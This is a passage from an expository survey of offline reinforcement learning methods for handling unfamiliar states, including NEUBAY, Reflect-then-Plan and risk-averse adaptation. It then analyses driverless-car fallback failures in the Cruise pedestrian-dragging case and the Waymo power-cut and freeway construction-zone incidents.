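They also concede that adaptation helps little in situations the data doesn't cover at all. In one of their examples, a driver could start down a side street and double back if conditions were bad. If no logged trip had used a side street, they would expect adaptation to do no better than staying on the main road. The unfamiliar state u is more like this second case, because an agent can choose between hypotheses about u only if its training produced some good ones.

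### Training without a penalty

APE-V adapts a set of value networks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* instead trains an agent in many possible worlds, with no uncertainty penalty. Its first example is a choice between two slot machines, repeated 100 times. The first machine pays 1 half the time, and the data contains no plays of the second. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, an agent plays the first machine forever. Without the penalty, it tries the second for a while and then sticks with whichever seems better. Ten tries of the second machine would lower the expected total from 50 to about 45 if it never pays, but would lead the agent to a total of 100 if it always pays.

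The full algorithm, NEUBAY, works like this:

1. It trains 100 models of the world on the same data.
2. For each simulated trip, it picks one model at random and continues from a point in a logged trip, using that model until the end.
3. It stops the trip at a step where the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data, but subtracts nothing for this.
4. It trains an agent with a memory of the whole trip on a mixture of logged and simulated steps.

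The world changes from one simulated trip to the next, so the agent has to work out from its early steps what kind of world it is in.

Without a penalty, overestimated values become a problem again, but longer trips help control them. For a trip of H steps, the training target is the sum of the discounted simulated rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value of the final state. If that estimate is 10 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the error adds 9.5 to the target after five steps but only about 0.8 after 256. Many of NEUBAY's trips ran for 64 to 512 steps. Lowering the stopping threshold to a level that 10% of logged steps exceed, which ends trips sooner, reduced the average score on 12 locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5.

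| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

In the last two rows, the rival is the best method that also learns a model of the world. NEUBAY averaged lower than the rival on all four benchmarks but set new best scores on 7 of the 33 datasets. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets of poor behaviour, 5 of the 7 with mediocre behaviour and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage.

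These scores are weak evidence about adaptation itself. Removing the agent's memory lowered the D4RL locomotion average only from 80.1 to 75.8, and the NeoRL average rose slightly. A walking robot apparently needs little information from earlier in the run. Memory was essential in the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, since removing it cut the average there from 43 to 1.

A small penalty left the D4RL locomotion average almost unchanged, and a suitable one raised the score on one hopper dataset from 54 to 106, but in the mazes every penalty tested reduced the average to 12 or less. The researchers chose two other settings for each dataset by running agents in the true environment, which a designer who has only logged data can't do.

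As in MOReL, ending simulated trips early gives the agent little practice in states like u. It learns to choose among worlds that differ moderately, but in much stranger states it has to extrapolate, as other agents do.

### Planning with an updated belief

A robot can also keep its trained policy and do extra planning on the street. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to condense everything the agent has observed on its trip into a belief about the environment. At each step, a planner draws several possible environments from this belief, simulates action sequences in each one, guided by the trained policy, and gives more weight to sequences with higher predicted returns. The agent takes its next action from the weighted average, then updates its belief and plans again.

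One of their tests starts the agent in unfamiliar states, which few offline benchmarks do. The team trained three kinds of policy on good data for three simulated bodies, then started them in states taken from random behaviour. Across the nine combinations, the average score fell from 94.8 with the usual starts to 65.8 with the unfamiliar ones. An older planner called LOOP, which keeps no belief about the environment, raised it to 77.8, and Reflect-then-Plan raised it to 81.4. Planning without a belief therefore achieved about three quarters of Reflect-then-Plan's improvement, and the belief may have added the rest.

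On the standard tasks, Reflect-then-Plan improved the trained policies by an average of 11.6%, compared with 5.3% for LOOP. Reflect-then-Plan uses more computation, so the team also tested LOOP with 16 times its usual number of samples. Reflect-then-Plan still scored higher in all six comparisons, though by less than one point in three of them.

The belief seems to matter more in some changed environments. On a steep slope, a half-cheetah policy scored 2,123 by itself, 3,245 with LOOP and 6,238 with Reflect-then-Plan. With a disabled joint, the two planners scored almost the same, 6,088 and 6,190.

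The method would have trouble at the gate, because half of the sampled environments would favour a push on the left and half a push on the right, and averaging the two gives a push in the middle. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a different way of sampling might suit such problems better. Their planner also treats each sampled environment as fixed until the end of the simulated sequence, so it doesn't account for what a failed push would reveal. It still subtracts a penalty when its models predict different returns.

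### Judging a policy by how well it improves

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) generalize from this work. They argue that if an agent will keep learning after deployment, offline training should produce an "adaptive policy prior", a starting policy that can still improve. This policy needs memory, and it must sometimes try actions missing from the data and be able to correct itself when they fail. The agent should explore when it expects to gain more by resolving its uncertainty than it would lose by exploring, which is the same calculation as at the gate. They propose several ways of adapting, including the on-the-spot retraining that Park and colleagues tested.

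Evidence for the wider position is still limited. Ni and colleagues note that offline benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves through use, and propose scoring agents on their total reward over several runs, with experience carried from one to the next. This would reward an agent for learning from an early mistake, but it assumes that there is always a next run. A robot that destroys itself on its first delivery can't make another, so a benchmark that resets it would greatly understate how serious the mistake was.

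### Adapting without gambling

An agent can update its beliefs and still give the most weight to bad outcomes. Ni and colleagues make this reply themselves, citing *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), which trains offline agents to avoid poor outcomes whether they come from ignorance or from chance. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) works out the combination in detail, with an agent that maximises the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 100%, this is the ordinary average, and a smaller α makes the agent more cautious.

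At the gate, suppose a wrong push is final with probability 5%. The robot gets 1 with probability 50%, 0.8 with probability 47.5%, and −10 with probability 2.5%. The average is 0.63, so an agent that maximises the average pushes. The worst 20% of outcomes average

(0.025 × (−10) + 0.175 × 0.8) / 0.2 = −0.55

so an agent with α at 20% turns back. If no wrong push could be final, the worst 20% would average 0.8, and the same agent would push.

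Rigter and colleagues tested their method on a betting game and on a simulated car that learns how busy different kinds of road are as it drives. In the game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds. Its chance of winning is probably high, but it doesn't know the exact odds.

| Task and aim | Average return | Worst 20% | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, ordinary average | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 |
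| Betting, α = 20% | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Betting, α = 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving, ordinary average | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Driving, α = 20% | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| Driving, α = 3% | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

With α at 3%, the betting agent almost always kept its 10 units instead of betting, so it had nothing to learn from. The car had to drive, and risk aversion raised its worst returns but lowered its average return considerably. The method also searches an enormous tree of possible futures, so the car needed over 200 seconds of computation for a trip of at most ten decisions, which is far too slow for real driving.

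### Knowing which mistakes are reversible

Risk aversion works only if the agent's beliefs give the disaster some probability. A robot that has never seen a canal may treat every wrong push as a small loss and learn otherwise only when it is too late to use the lesson. The agent in Plaut and colleagues' example of two untried actions faces the same problem.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measured how much reversibility matters to agents that learn by acting, without being reset to the start. In one task, the agent steers a point towards a goal past a region that pulls it inwards. The pull is stronger than the agent's motor in the irreversible version and slightly weaker in the reversible version, and everything else is the same. With the region at its largest, agents using each of three learning methods ended up trapped in almost every run of the irreversible version and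 in none of the reversible version. Two of the three methods were designed to learn how to return to the start.

They then trained a safety layer to predict whether the agent could still return, and to take over when the chance looked too low. The layer cut the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero with a small region and from 85% to 21% with a medium one, but made almost no difference with a large one (89% against 88%).

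Accurate prediction may not be enough to prevent failure, as in an experiment where a robot arm pushed a cube near a table edge. At one of the hardest settings, the predictor separated recoverable states from unrecoverable ones almost perfectly, yet the cube was lost in 95% of runs with or without the safety layer, because the arm could not reach around to block a cube that was already sliding. A perfect predictor did no better, so any useful decision would have had to come earlier.

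These predictors learned from labels that a real robot can't collect. To produce them, the simulator saved each state, tried various ways of getting back, and then restored the saved state. Predictors that used camera images also failed to generalize to very different kinds of task. An estimate of reversibility can therefore be unreliable in an unfamiliar state for the same reason as an estimate of value.

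A designer can give software agents some of this knowledge beforehand. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents into those that change nothing outside the agent, those that another action can undo, and those that nothing can reasonably undo. Respective examples would be reading a file, renaming it and emailing it to a customer. Such labels are practical because an action such as renaming a file has much the same effect wherever the agent does it.

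Whether a delivery robot can undo an action depends on where it is. Rolling forward ten centimetres is easy to undo on a pavement but may be impossible at the edge of a canal.

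## Deployed driverless cars: when stopping is the fallback

Stopping seems to be the most reversible action a vehicle can take, because a stopped vehicle can usually start again. Driverless taxis use stopping as a fallback on public roads, and official filings describe some cases where this went wrong. These cars are not known to use pessimistic value estimates, so their record is evidence about stopping as a fallback, not about the value methods.

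### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the stopped state at the end of a fallback a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. A car should reach this condition when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip, for instance because a sensor has failed or the weather is outside what its designers built it for. A driverless car has to reach it by itself.

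Despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not carry the lowest available risk. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it is only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

A car can stop in its lane or pull over first. Stopping in the lane takes a second or two at city speeds and requires little knowledge of the surroundings, but other traffic may hit the car or get stuck behind it. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to keep driving, perhaps for a whole block, using sensors and software that may have just failed.

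### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her while pulling over. Cruise commissioned a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate. Koopman combined their reports into one timeline, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

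| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, apart from brief detections |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
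| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion and a front wheel spins |
| 5.8 | The car reacts to the wheel slip by slowing to a stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she survived with severe injuries. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities regulator, gives the same distance.

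The car first failed to recognise the situation. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own location. Without those errors it would have made an emergency stop. An alarm for unfamiliar states might not have helped, because the car had classified the crash as a familiar type, a light knock on the side, after which pulling over is often sensible.

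The fallback was also a poor choice given how little information the car had. Suppose the harm of blocking a lane for a minute is 1 and the harm of moving with a person underneath is 10,000. Pulling over then makes sense only if the chance that someone is there is below about 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but the car had correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact and had then driven over something. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

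Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Five seconds is a short delay for a stationary car on a street with a 25 mph limit. The staff were too late to help only because the car had waited just a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move again.

The dragging ended when the car detected that its wheels were not moving it as they should, and a simple rule made it stop. The rule did not depend on recognising the pedestrian. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The first, hard stop was similar, because the car braked for an unidentified object that it treated as something that might be a person. In both cases the car responded sensibly to a sign that something was wrong without identifying the problem, whereas the pull-over relied on a specific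 diagnosis that was false.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, turned on their hazard lights and stopped instead of crossing. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

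Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and Waymo acknowledges that the resulting delays contributed to congestion in some cases.

The cars mostly seem to have recognised what they were looking at. Their weakness was depending on help that came late. Delays grow when requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute together. If the fleet normally sends five a minute, most operators are free at any moment. If a power cut raises that to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a car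 that asks then will wait ten minutes for a reply that would normally take half a minute.

A power cut gives every car a reason to request help at the same time, whereas separate breakdowns are spread over the day. The theorems about mentors don't cover this, because they involve only one agent. A company that sizes its support team for an average day will be short-staffed on the days when its cars' uncertainty is highest.

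A car should also request help before it enters an intersection, because it blocks only one lane at the stop line but can block two roads from the middle. A single stopped taxi is a nuisance, but dozens can close a district to fire engines. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Operators may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each request without accounting for the other cars.

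Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Pulling over was the better fallback here, and presumably safe because nobody was trapped under the cars. The company then began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". That should reduce the backlog, but it removes some human checks, and Waymo doesn't report how often those checks had prevented mistakes.

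California has since made rules for how companies and local officials handle such emergencies, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April. According to Sierra Daily News, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter. Any car already inside must leave, so stopping there would break the rule. The 30-second limit applies only to first responders' calls, so a car could still wait much longer for its own company's staff.

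### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. In these incidents, the cars usually failed to stop or slow down when they should have. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes the first two groups of incidents. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

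Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These causes need different fixes. Improving the fallback doesn't help if the car fails to recognise the zone, because it then has no reason to use the fallback. If the car recognises the zone but swerves into it to avoid something else, the software has ranked the two dangers wrongly. Waymo does not report in the filing how many of the seven cars made each mistake, or what the other hazards were.

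The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. On a freeway, slowing down has an advantage over the usual fallbacks of stopping in the lane, which is a serious hazard, and pulling onto the shoulder, which may be full of workers. The car can also slow down when it only suspects a construction zone. But slowing down isn't always enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, for a defect that meant a car on faster roads might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

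Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance when a car enters a construction zone. An operator who joins at that point is late, because a car at 60 mph covers 88 feet a second and would be a third of a mile into the zone after a 20-second delay. Seven cars made the same error on one day, so the requests for help may again arrive together.

According to the July filing, freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, although *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts their return in late July. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a later recall filing that lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes.

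California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesman who called the operations an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. The department cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The taxis could still use city streets. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

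Waymo also paused freeway trips elsewhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Like a pessimistic value estimate, the pause keeps the cars out of a situation they handle badly but does not give them a better fallback.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. Some earlier reports gave 3,871, the figure from the July recall. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for this problem and knew of no collisions or injuries from it. The other recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police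 were directing traffic by hand. Those cars stopped but moved again too soon, much as the Cruise car did, so a fallback needs rules for when to end it as well as when to start it.

### What incident reports leave out

When a fallback prevents a crash, it rarely makes the news. Suppose one company's cars stop 10,000 times a month because their software has low confidence, which prevents 50 crashes and causes one. Another company's cars stop 100 times, which prevents none and causes one. Each company has one crash in the public record, even though the first company's rule prevented far more crashes than it caused. The Cruise case shows that pulling over can be disastrous, but not that it does more harm than good on average.

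Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals is unusual because it counts successes. But Waymo does not say how many cars got stuck, how long they waited, or how many crossings a person had to approve, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the rule failed, let alone how many crashes it prevented. The freeway filings also omit information needed to calculate a failure rate, because they list the closures that cars entered but not the ones they passed correctly. Eight incidents in five weeks could therefore mean a higher failure rate than in spring or just more driving.

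The reports also depend on what companies disclose. Fortune (2024) found that Cruise at first told some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, which would have made it look as if stopping had worked. The Quinn Emanuel report concludes that Cruise played or tried to play the full video, but that in three meetings poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud.

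To measure what a fallback prevents, a company would have to record every time its cars used it, including the uneventful stops, and estimate what would have happened otherwise. It could replay each case in simulation with the car driving on. The result would depend on how the simulated drivers and pedestrians behaved and, for a case like the Cruise collision, on whether the simulation included a person under the car.
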